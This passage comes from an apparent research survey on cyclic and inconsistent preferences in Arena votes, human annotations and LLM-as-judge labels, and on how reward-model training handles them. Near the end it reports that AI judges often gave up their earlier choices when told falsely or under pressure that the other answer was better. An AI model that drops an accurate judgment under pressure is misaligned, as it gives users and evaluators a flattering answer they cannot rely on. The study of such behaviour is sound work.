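Arena's data are good for testing one-score models because visitors have compared enough pairs of AI models to form many cycles. But the data can't show whether any one person's preferences are cyclic. To test that, the same person would have to compare three answers to the same prompt, two at a time. Each Arena vote covers only two answers to a prompt the voter wrote, and prompts are "almost never reused across pairs", according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, which describes one release of the data. Combining a person's votes on different prompts doesn't solve this, because she can prefer model A's code to B's, B's poem to C's and C's translation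 to A's without contradicting herself.

Linking each person's votes wouldn't help much. The log of 1.8 million votes identifies voters only by a code derived from their IP address. Among 1.26 million votes on models that hadn't changed, Chen and colleagues found just 3,437 cases where the same code judged the same pair more than a month apart.

### A small cyclic component

Xing analysed 57,477 votes on 64 models. The votes came from a dataset that LMSYS (2024), which then ran Arena, released for a contest to predict people's votes. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest group of models connected by these pairs had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Linking 32 models without forming a cycle takes 31 pairs, so the other 43 pairs each add an independent cycle to test.

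The cyclic component accounted for 4.2% of the squared log-odds, weighted by the number of votes. Some of this is sampling noise, which would produce a cyclic component even if a Bradley-Terry model were exactly right. To estimate how much, Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the fitted Bradley-Terry model, with the same number of votes on each pair. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and rarely reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

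Using one score per model loses 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or about 0.0013 bits after correcting for noise. By comparison, a vote between two evenly matched models carries one bit. Under Xing's approximation for small log-odds, the corrected loss corresponds to a typical error of about 2 percentage points in the predicted win rate. With about 200 votes per pair, chance alone typically shifts a win rate by 3.5 points, so a 2-point error is hard to see in any single pair and is detectable only because the test combines all 43 cycles.

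The result also held when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair, but it weakened when each tie counted as half a win for both models (p = 0.06). The excess was largest for coding prompts, where the cyclic share was 8.1%, compared with an expected 4.5%. Xing had predicted this because code takes more attention to evaluate, but there were too few votes to be confident (p = 0.088).

None of this requires majority choices to form a cycle, but *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) reports apparent majority cycles in several small tables of Arena win rates. Among image generators, for example, B beat D 52% of the time, D beat C 52% and C beat B 51%. There was no such cycle among five text models. The paper doesn't report a test of whether sampling noise could explain the cycles, and it takes about 10,000 votes to distinguish 51% from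 50% with reasonable confidence. In every table, one model beat all the others, so even if the cycles are real, they don't affect first place.

### More lopsided votes between near-copies

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for the pairs where a Bradley-Terry model goes wrong. They sorted pairs by how closely the models were related, before looking at any votes:

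- Versions are the same model at different dates or in different modes, such as GPT-4 from March and June 2023.
- Sizes belong to one generation, such as Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.
- Same-lab pairs come from one developer but different generations.

All other pairs were unrelated. Bakshi and colleagues then gave each type of pair a multiplier k, so that the log-odds of choosing x over y are

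k(r(x) − r(y)).

They set k to 1 for unrelated pairs. A k above 1 means that votes are more lopsided than the scores imply. On Arena's log of 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024, their estimate of k was highest for versions, at 1.37, followed by sizes at 1.26 and same-lab pairs at 1.12. All three 95% intervals lay above 1, running from 1.20 to 1.76 for versions, from 1.14 to 1.34 for sizes and from 1.01 to 1.19 for pairs from the same lab.

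Suppose the scores imply that a new version will beat the old one 70% of the time. The log-odds are 0.85, and multiplying them by 1.37 gives 1.16, which corresponds to a win rate of 76%. A predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 50% stays the same.

The effect is visible without fitting multipliers. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against other models implied a win rate of only 60.3%. The log-odds around a cycle through those other models therefore sum to about 0.19, not zero.

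These multipliers can't create a majority cycle, because the higher-scoring model in each pair still wins more than half the time. But they can violate strong stochastic transitivity. If a new version scores 0.4, the old version 0 and an unrelated model −0.1, the new version beats the old one 63% of the time and the old one beats the unrelated model 52% of the time. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the new version should then beat the unrelated model at least 63% of the time, but the formula gives 62%.

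Related models also tie more often. Ties made up 44% of votes between versions of the same model and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. These figures appear to include votes for "both are bad", since plain ties were only 18.7% of all votes. So when people compare related models, they either see no winner or favor one of them more consistently than the scores predict.

The estimates depend somewhat on how Bakshi and colleagues treated ties, but every version of the analysis in this table gives multipliers above 1.

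| Analysis | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, without ties | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties modelled as a separate outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Each tie counted as half a win for both models | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Coding prompts only | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| New scores for each model every week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Each model's first four weeks removed | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
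| Votes from 2025 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

Arena chooses which models to pair and often tests a new model heavily at launch. The weekly scores and the removal of launch weeks address this problem with its data. A bigger limitation is that the main estimates rest on only 17 pairs of models for versions and 49 for sizes, however many votes each pair received.

The last row is a replication with 135,634 votes on 53 newer models. Together, the three multipliers differ significantly from 1 (p = 0.004, or 0.008 after allowing for extra variation in the votes), but the individual estimates are imprecise. Arena had also changed by then. LMArena (2025), the site's renamed operator, reports that a redesign launched in May 2025 let visitors continue a conversation after voting. Two newly drawn models then received the previous winning answer as context. About 30% of votes in the release came from such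 follow-ups.

### The effect on the leaderboard

Correcting for these relationships hardly changes the leaderboard. On the 2024 log, Bakshi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.9999 between the rankings before and after the correction. No model moved by more than 8 points on the Elo scale, a chess rating system in which 8 points change the chance of winning an even match by about one percentage point. The order barely moves because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models, and a multiplier increases the favourite's lead without changing which model is the favourite.

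The correction matters more to a developer deciding whether a new version is better than the old one. On held-out votes, Bakshi and colleagues found that plain scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to zero. Their correction roughly halved this error. But when they estimated the correction on earlier votes and applied it to new releases, the improvement in predicted win rates was too small to establish.

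A developer can avoid the problem by asking people to compare the two versions directly. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. If the new version faced only unrelated opponents, the plain scores were still off by about 2.5 points no matter how many votes were collected.

### Limited attention or similarity?

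Xing's attention model also multiplies the difference between two options by a number that varies from pair to pair. If limited attention is the main reason for this variation, votes should be closest to 50-50 when differences are hard to notice. Near-copies should be among the hardest answers to tell apart, yet votes between them are more decisive than the scores predict.

Bakshi and colleagues instead draw on the older idea that similar options share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so people compare them on the few details that differ. The person who always prefers Paris plus a dollar to Paris alone, but is torn between either trip and Rome, is an extreme case. A model with correlated noise, like that of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, can express this idea, because noise that two answers share cancels when people compare them. If the noise is equally variable for every model, with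 correlation ρ between related models and none between unrelated ones, then

k = 1 / √(1 − ρ).

A multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47.

The text of the answers partly supports this explanation. In the 2025 data, votes were more decisive when two models used more similar wording, and the models' family relationships added almost nothing to the prediction. In data from June to August 2024, similar formatting was the best predictor, but family relationships still added information. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor in both datasets. Votes were less decisive when answers differed a lot in length, which fits Shubatt and Yang's finding that people choose less consistently when options involve sharper trade-offs.

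Because tie rates are high, limited attention may still play some role. Voters who can't see a difference may call a tie, and removing ties would then remove the least attentive votes. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the multipliers stay above 1 even when each tie counts as half a win for each model.

The results are therefore evidence against the idea that limited attention explains why related models differ from unrelated ones. Voters may still miss important differences between unrelated models' answers.

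### Mixing prompts and voters

Both explanations concern how a person compares two answers, but averaging over different types of prompt can produce the same pattern by itself. Suppose a new version of an AI model, its predecessor and an unrelated rival answer equal numbers of coding and writing prompts, and a Bradley-Terry model fits the votes on each type of prompt perfectly. The new version and its predecessor are both strong at coding and weak at writing.

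| Comparison | Coding | Writing | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version over old | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| New version over rival | 92% | 18% | 55% |
| Old version over rival | 88% | 12% | 50% |

Across all prompts, the old version and the rival beat each other equally often, and the new version beats the rival 55% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model would therefore predict that the new version beats the old one 55% of the time, but the true figure is 62%. The prediction is too low because the new version's advantage over the old one is the same on every prompt, while each version's strengths and weaknesses against the rival vary by prompt and largely cancel out.

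The calculation also works if the columns are two groups of voters with different tastes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that groups in Arena's data differ substantially in which of two models they prefer. With the released data, it is often impossible to tell which votes came from the same person. For example, the data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) does not identify voters, although one person may have cast several votes.

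Bakshi and colleagues tested the effect of mixing by sorting prompts into 20 topics and scoring each model separately on each topic. If differences between these topics were the cause, the multipliers should have fallen towards 1. In the 2025 data they rose, to 1.46 for versions, 1.20 for sizes and 1.24 for same-lab pairs. But a topic such as coding still contains many kinds of prompt, and the test doesn't address differences between voters. Xing also acknowledges that mixing prompts and voters could produce the cyclic component.

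Voters' standards also changed over time. Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pairs of unchanged models rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. This change is unlikely to explain the multipliers, because the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, when people cast most of the votes. The multiplier for versions also hardly changed when Bakshi and colleagues fitted separate scores for each week.

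### Menus of three answers

Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can't reveal whether a near-copy of a model takes votes mainly from that model, as the blue bus takes riders from the red bus. Bakshi and colleagues tested this using language models as judges. Eight models answered 200 prompts from Arena, and four judges chose among two or three answers 138,400 times in total.

Some menus contained two related models and an outsider. In others, an unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of the two relatives. Under Luce's axiom, this replacement shouldn't change the odds between the outsider and the remaining relative. But the outsider's log-odds against that relative were 0.10 higher when both relatives were present (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). A shift of that size would turn an even split between the two into about 52.5% for the outsider and 47.5% for the relative.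 In the original bus example, where the near-copy takes votes only from the option it copies, the shift would be 0.69.

The shift was smaller when the researchers compared choices within each prompt, averaging 0.03 (interval −0.03 to 0.09). Two judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, still showed a clear shift of 0.12 each, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did not.

Mixing prompts could explain the difference. Suppose Luce's formula holds on every prompt, and models A and B are related but C is not. On half the prompts, A and B each have a value of 4 and C has a value of 1. On the other half, A and B each have a value of 1 and C has a value of 4. If the menu contains only A and C, each gets 50% of choices overall. When B is added, C gets 39% and A and B get 31% each. C is now chosen more often than A, although Luce's axiom holds on each prompt. This explanation requires related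 models to do well on the same prompts, and they tended to do so in the judges' choices. The correlation between their win rates across prompts was 0.25 to 0.35, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models.

There is less evidence from people. In the 2024 dataset PRISM, 1,396 people saw two to four answers on one screen and rated each from 1 to 100. Bakshi and colleagues treated the top-rated answer as the person's choice. Ratings of related models moved together, as the similarity explanation predicts, with a correlation of 0.50 for versions of the same model and 0.14 for unrelated models. But only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, clearly took votes from each other, with a shift of 0.40 (interval 0.08 to 0.69). The shift for all versions together was 0.17, with an interval that included zero, and there was almost no shift for different sizes of the same model or for pairs from the same lab.

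### Other human comparisons

MultiPref, a dataset published in 2025, avoids one of Arena's weaknesses because its creators set in advance how often each pair of models would be compared. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons. Bakshi and colleagues estimated multipliers of 1.47 for sizes and 1.11 for same-lab pairs, but both intervals included 1. The dataset had only six models, so it had one or two pairs of each type.

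Reward models score answers rather than AI models, so the closest parallel to near-copies is two answers from the same model. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the effect in a dataset of human judgments of summaries published in 2020. They allowed the quality of summaries from the same model to vary, so that ordinary variation wouldn't look like a higher multiplier. Across 177,467 comparisons, the multiplier for two summaries from the same model was 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24), but in the data used to train reward models it was only 1.02 (0.94 to 1.08). Votes between AI-written summaries were also less decisive when the summaries were more similar in meaning, the opposite of the pattern on Arena. Bakshi and colleagues consider the test inconclusive, so it is unclear whether their finding applies to reward models.

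The human data in these tests are all more than a year old, and some are much older.

| Data | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Published in 2020 | 177,467 comparisons |
| PRISM | Models from late 2023, published in 2024 | 7,990 menus, 21 models |
| Arena votes analysed by Xing | Released in May 2024 | 57,477 votes, 64 models |
| Arena's main log | April 2023 to August 2024 | 1.8 million votes, 129 models |
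| Arena votes with answer text | June to August 2024 | 106,134 votes |
| MultiPref | Published in 2025 | 10,461 comparisons, six models |
| Arena replication | April to July 2025 | 135,634 votes, 53 models |

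## How consistent annotators and AI judges are

Most datasets for training reward models, like Arena's votes, can't show whether any one person's preferences are cyclic. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, for example, is a list of separate pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected answer.

Some developers collect rankings instead. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in 2022, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs and 84 triples, and none of the triples can be cyclic. Even someone like the flat-hunter, whose pairwise choices always run in a circle, would produce no cycles, because a ranking forces her to put one option last. Ranking is a faster way to collect pairs, but the results can differ from direct pairwise choices. Butler and Pogrebna's students often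 gave rankings that contradicted their own pairwise choices. Pairs from different annotators' rankings can still form a majority cycle, as Condorcet's three voters do.

Votes on web forums have a similar effect. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million comparisons of long answers to questions, partly from a dataset of Reddit and Stack Exchange comments. That dataset mainly treats one comment as preferred to another if it appeared later but has a higher score. This rule can't produce a cycle, because each preferred comment is both newer and higher-scoring than the one it is preferred to. The rule gives no preference when the later comment has the lower score. In data like these, transitivity comes from the collection method, so it isn't evidence that people's preferences are transitive.

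### Annotators who change their ratings

Ratings can't reveal cycles either, because numbers always have an order, but repeated ratings show how stable someone's judgments are. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for unstable judgments in PRISM, where people rated AI answers from 1 to 100, and PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They used software to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

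They also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar prompts. This figure seems to come from a much larger set of about 44,000 pairs, which they matched by prompt alone. PRISM participants rated several different answers to each prompt, and someone who gives a good answer 80 and a bad one 40 is not being inconsistent.

The clearest evidence is 44 cases in which the same person gave the same model's identical answer to the same prompt ratings that differed by 15 to 90 points. One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real opinion, 14 to people forming a preference on the spot, four to mistakes such as careless reading and one to a real but unsettled opinion. These categories are their interpretation of the content. Context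 may also explain some of the changes, because PRISM participants could see up to four answers at once, and a greeting may look better next to worse answers.

In PluriHarms, the researchers picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent.

| Topic of the two prompts | Average harm ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
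| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

The reactor prompts may not be equivalent. One mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output, and people rated the first 15 points higher on average. The app prompts are better evidence of inconsistency because their average ratings were nearly equal, yet more than a fifth of people rated them over 30 points apart.

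### Noise or minority views?

One way to deal with inconsistent annotators is to drop them. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points, but both figures overstate the effect of filtering.

This analysis measured inconsistency differently. It sorted prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, then divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random selections of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that.

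The labels come from simulated panels of five annotators. Panels of consistent annotators reached a different majority label from whole-group panels on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent annotators did so on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% appears to combine both counts (28 of 150). If so, filtering out inconsistent annotators changes about 11% of the labels.

A low consistency score can also reflect a considered view rather than noise. Suppose one annotator judges prompts by topic, rating every privacy prompt 90 and every financial prompt 30. Another judges by severity, rating mild requests 20 and serious ones 90 in both topics. The second annotator's ratings vary much more within each topic, so she counts as less consistent, even if she would give the same ratings a second time. Dropping people like her would remove a minority view about what makes a prompt harmful. It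 would also make the labels stricter, since the less consistent annotators were more lenient on average. It may not exclude any particular social group, though, because demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

Repeating items is a better way to separate noise from minority views. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

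### Swapped choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people recognise their own choices. Fifty online participants each read 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF and picked the better answer in each pair. After half of the choices, participants saw their chosen answer alone on a new page and were asked to explain why they chose it. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and an earlier experiment with photographs of faces found a similar rate.

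The result doesn't show that the original choices were random or cyclic. The experiment didn't measure how often people would have changed their minds, because nobody saw the same pair twice, and it couldn't detect cycles without having someone compare three answers to the same prompt. Someone could pick the same answer every time she saw a pair and still fail to notice a moment later that she was looking at the wrong text, especially with no label and no second answer on the page.

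Some people may have noticed the swap and said nothing. In 69 of the 200 cases, the person's explanation fitted their original answer rather than the swapped one on the screen. It fitted the swapped answer in 42 cases and was too vague to tell in 71. These counts are approximate because language models did the initial sorting of the explanations.

Ordinary annotation records the original choice and nobody swaps the answers, so the 91% figure is also not an error rate for preference datasets. The participants' agreement with HH-RLHF's existing labels, on only 56% of pairs, is more relevant, although this figure mixes unstable choices with real differences of opinion.

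### Flipped labels

Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly flipping some of the labels. The models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters, both small by current standards. Flipping 10% of labels reduced the smaller model's accuracy on new pairs by 0.9 percentage points, and flipping 30% reduced it by 4.5. But the average difference in score between chosen and rejected answers halved when Wu flipped about 16% of labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

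The score difference in a Bradley-Terry model should shrink as labels get noisier, though Wu presents this as damage that accuracy doesn't reveal. Suppose people choose A over B 80% of the time, and a random process then flips 20% of the labels. A now wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still has the higher score. With enough labels, random flips at any rate below 50% preserve the majority choice on every pair, so they can't create a majority cycle.

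Whether the reward model still selects good answers matters more. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, selected the one each reward model scored highest, and evaluated the selected answers with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The noisy models' own scores for the selected answers kept rising with the number of answers available, but this would happen with any scoring method, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four.

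The damage was much worse when Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in score. This nearly destroyed what the models learned, whereas flipping the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. People are also least consistent on close calls, but their inconsistency should do less damage than Wu's flips, because Wu reversed every one of these labels and a person who guesses will still get about half of them right.

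### Scores and direct comparisons

Preference reversals occur with AI answers as well as with bets. In 2023, Bansal, Dang and Grover reported that both human and AI annotators can express different preferences among the same answers when they rate them than when they rank them. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues investigated one reason for this, using AI judges from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

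In one experiment, a model rewrote the answer a judge had rejected from each pair to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. Its instructions were to keep the factual content unchanged, including any errors. The judges then changed their choice about 35% of the time when they compared the two answers directly. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, their preference changed only about 9% of the time.

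Scores may be more stable partly because they are less sensitive. In another test, where the original answer and the rewritten version followed the user's instructions equally well, judges gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. A tie was correct here, but equal scores would hide the difference if one answer were slightly better. Still, scores were also more reliable when the answers did differ in quality. When an answer broke one or two formatting instructions but sounded assertive, direct comparisons became much less accurate, while scores remained about as accurate as before.

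### Counting cycles in AI judges' choices

An AI judge can compare every pair of answers to a prompt, so cycles are easy to count. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used three AI models' answers to each instruction in the AlpacaEval benchmark. A judge compared all three pairs of answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged its preferences over the two orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was always between 21% and 23%, close to the 25% expected from coin flips.

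A judge that favours one position can produce cycles regardless of the answers' content. If it always picks the first answer, and A is shown before B, B before C and C before A, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A. On more than 96% of instructions, the order of the answers affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three choices. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer intransitive cases than picking an order at random, but some remained even where the order didn't change any of its choices. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased intransitivity, and allowing ties increased both.

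Averaging over all instructions removed the cycles, so no three of the 20 models beat one another in a circle. But the win rates didn't fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o beat each other equally often, yet GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time. AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rate against one fixed opponent, so the ranking can depend on which opponent is used. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the opponent in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

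Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four LLM judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle. For fluency, up to 67% of documents did. They argue that the low average rates hide widespread inconsistency.

Each document's eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a low rate of cyclic triples can leave many documents with at least one cycle. Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest rate, 0.8%. If its cycles were scattered at random, about 36% of documents would have at least one, close to the actual 33%. Mistral Small 3.1's cycles were more concentrated in particular documents. At its rate of 4.1%, random scatter would put a cycle in about 90% of documents, but only half had one. On the worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic, more than the 14 expected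 if coin flips had decided every comparison.

The table combines these results with counts by Jahan and colleagues and by Tripathi and colleagues.

| Judge | Released | Study | Cyclic or intransitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2023 | Xu and colleagues | 21–23% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 2023 | Xu and colleagues | 4.0–8.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | Tripathi and colleagues | 10.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | Tripathi and colleagues | 7.6% |
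| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | Gupta and Kumar | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | Gupta and Kumar | 1.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2024 | Gupta and Kumar | 2.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 2025 | Gupta and Kumar | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Jahan and colleagues | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | Jahan and colleagues | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | Jahan and colleagues | 15.3% |

The last three figures probably aren't comparable with the others. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as testable only if the first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. They exclude it if, for example, B beats both A and C. A cyclic triple always passes this filter, but a transitive one passes only if B is in the middle of the judge's ranking, which happens about a third of the time if the labels A, B and C are assigned at random. If the percentages are shares of testable triples, 4.7% to 15.3% corresponds to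 about 1.6% to 5.7% of all triples.

In two of the studies, the stronger judge had fewer cycles. But newer judges aren't always more consistent, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's cycle rate was about three times GPT-4o's in the same test. All of these judges are more than a year old, and none is among the leading models of late 2026.

### Few cycles, but a different ranking each time

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, count cycles with a formula from the statisticians Kendall and Smith that needs only the number of wins for each option. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats the other two. An option with s wins plays this role in s(s − 1)/2 triples. With n options, the number of cyclic triples is therefore

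n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − (sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all options).

The flat-hunter's three flats form one triple and have one win each, so the formula gives 1 − 0 = 1 cycle.

Having few cycles doesn't mean that a judge would produce the same ranking again. A judge that made up a random ranking for each run and stuck to it would never cycle, but its rankings would change between runs. Another judge could give the same cyclic answers every time. Pokharel and colleagues found a milder version of this contrast when three small models ranked homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. On all four datasets, Llama 3 8B had the fewest cycles, but Qwen 2.5 7B had the most repeatable rankings. Qwen also had the most cycles on three of the four.

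### Several rankings in one model

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open models, including the relatively recent Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, repeating each comparison with different wordings and in both orders. In nearly every case, violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than random variation around a single ranking could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. The models compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, so the results may not carry over to judging AI answers.

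Some of these violations were cycles. For example, when asked which of two people a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B tended to pick a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues explain these patterns as a mixture of rankings, like those of the academic whose preferred meeting place depends on the day. For Gemma 4, one ranking was enough on three of the tasks, but jokes required about three. They suggest that a model contains several coherent perspectives, which may come from the many authors and annotators behind its training data. The factual tasks cast some doubt on this, because OLMo 3 7B needed almost five rankings of American cities by population, and only one can be correct. At least some of the extra rankings must therefore be patterns of error.

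### Replacing the third answer

An AI judge's ranking of two answers can also depend on which other answers are in the list. Tripathi and colleagues asked Llama 3 models to rank answers A, B and C, and then A, B and D. If independence of irrelevant alternatives held, replacing C with D would never change the order of A and B.

| Judge | A and B reversed, replaced answer shown last | A and B reversed, replaced answer shown first |
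|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Some of these reversals may be noise, because a judge might also change the order if it ranked the same three answers again. But noise wouldn't easily explain why reversals were much more common when the replaced answer came first. Tripathi and colleagues didn't choose C or D to be inferior to one particular answer, so this doesn't test the attraction effect. Bakshi and colleagues' menus with near-copies are more like the classic experiments on that effect.

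### Do AI labels remove human inconsistency?

AI models don't necessarily reproduce the cycles found in people's choices. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models choices between gambles from Tversky's experiments and a later replication. Across five sets of gambles and six ways of writing the question, they found only 11 clear violations of transitivity, all in versions fine-tuned for chat or following instructions.

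But passing these tests doesn't show that a model has a stable ranking. Song and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and combined the results, so a model that always picked the gamble shown first would choose each gamble in a pair 50% of the time. Those results would satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality.

AI judges can also be led to abandon their choices. Wu told 15 judges, mostly models from 2024 and 2025, that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected. Nine accepted the false claim no more than 1.5% of the time, but their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the judges first gave only a choice, without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, although six models still corrected the mistake nearly every time. Pressure was much more effective than the false claim, and the median judge switched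 91% of the time when Wu said that the other answer was much better and that the judge should reconsider.

Ordinary labelling exposes judges to differences in style and length, though not to this kind of pressure. In the test by Jahan and colleagues, GPT-4o disagreed with the human label on 419 comparisons and chose the longer answer in 248 of them. A bias like this can do more harm in an AI judge than in a single annotator. Individual quirks partly cancel out when many people label a dataset, but if one judge labels all of it, the same bias affects every pair and remains when the judge is asked again.

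Jahan and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model to predict people's choices from nine features of each answer, such as completeness and coherence. The model scores each answer by a weighted sum of these features, so its choices never form a cycle. It agreed with the human labels 68% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4o, which did produce cycles. Removing cycles from labels is easy, but that alone doesn't bring the labels closer to what people prefer.

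## Training on preference data that break the assumptions

A model that gives each answer one score must get wrong at least one comparison in any cycle. Developers can accept this and clean the data, train a model that represents cycles, or collect data that show why the labels conflict. One score per answer is still the usual choice, and an October 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues presents it as the standard method.

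### Keeping one score and cleaning the labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, argue that open reward models perform poorly mainly because their training data are poor. They collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and used 26 million to train Bradley-Terry reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their cleaning process worked roughly as follows:

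1. People labelled a sample of pairs under a strict protocol, using search engines to check facts and AI tools to run code.
2. AI judges labelled similar pairs, with the human labels as examples. The team trained a reward model on the results and used its mistakes to decide which pairs to label next.
3. For the millions of remaining pairs, the team kept a label without further checks if the reward model agreed with it. AI judges re-examined the others.
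4. As a further check, a label had to agree with a second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, and with either the AI judges or the first reward model.
5. In an experimental version, the team reversed the labels of discarded pairs and put them back.

The best standard model averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model with a full set of results. Adding the reversed labels raised the standard model's average to 88.6%. On a benchmark of real human preferences, the standard model matched the human choice 77.3% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the earlier model. Cleaning mattered, because adding 12 million uncleaned pairs in an earlier version of the experiment brought no improvement.

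Suppose the labels for one prompt put A above B, B above C and C above A. At least one label must conflict with the second reward model's ranking. If the team reverses that label, the cycle becomes a ranking. This is right if the label was a mistake, but not if the labels came from Condorcet's three voters. In that case, if the reward model ranks A above B above C, the filter replaces the majority's choice of C over A with the minority's choice of A over C.

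Most prompts in such datasets have too few answers to form a cycle, so the effect on margins may matter more. If 70% of people prefer A to B, and a filter removes nine in ten of the labels for B, A wins 96% of the remaining comparisons. Reversing those labels instead raises A's share to 97%. The trained model will then treat a contested preference as nearly unanimous. The Skywork team recorded how controversial each pair was and used this to vary the examples and guide annotators, but they still gave each pair one winner.

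Most of the benchmarks can't reveal this loss, because they label one answer as better and measure how often the reward model ranks it first. The part of RewardBench 2 that includes equally good answers is an exception, but the results on it aren't good evidence that cleaning did any harm. The standard model scored 81.2%, well below the 90.6% of an earlier model that it beat overall, but above the 74.1% of the team's previous model of the same size.

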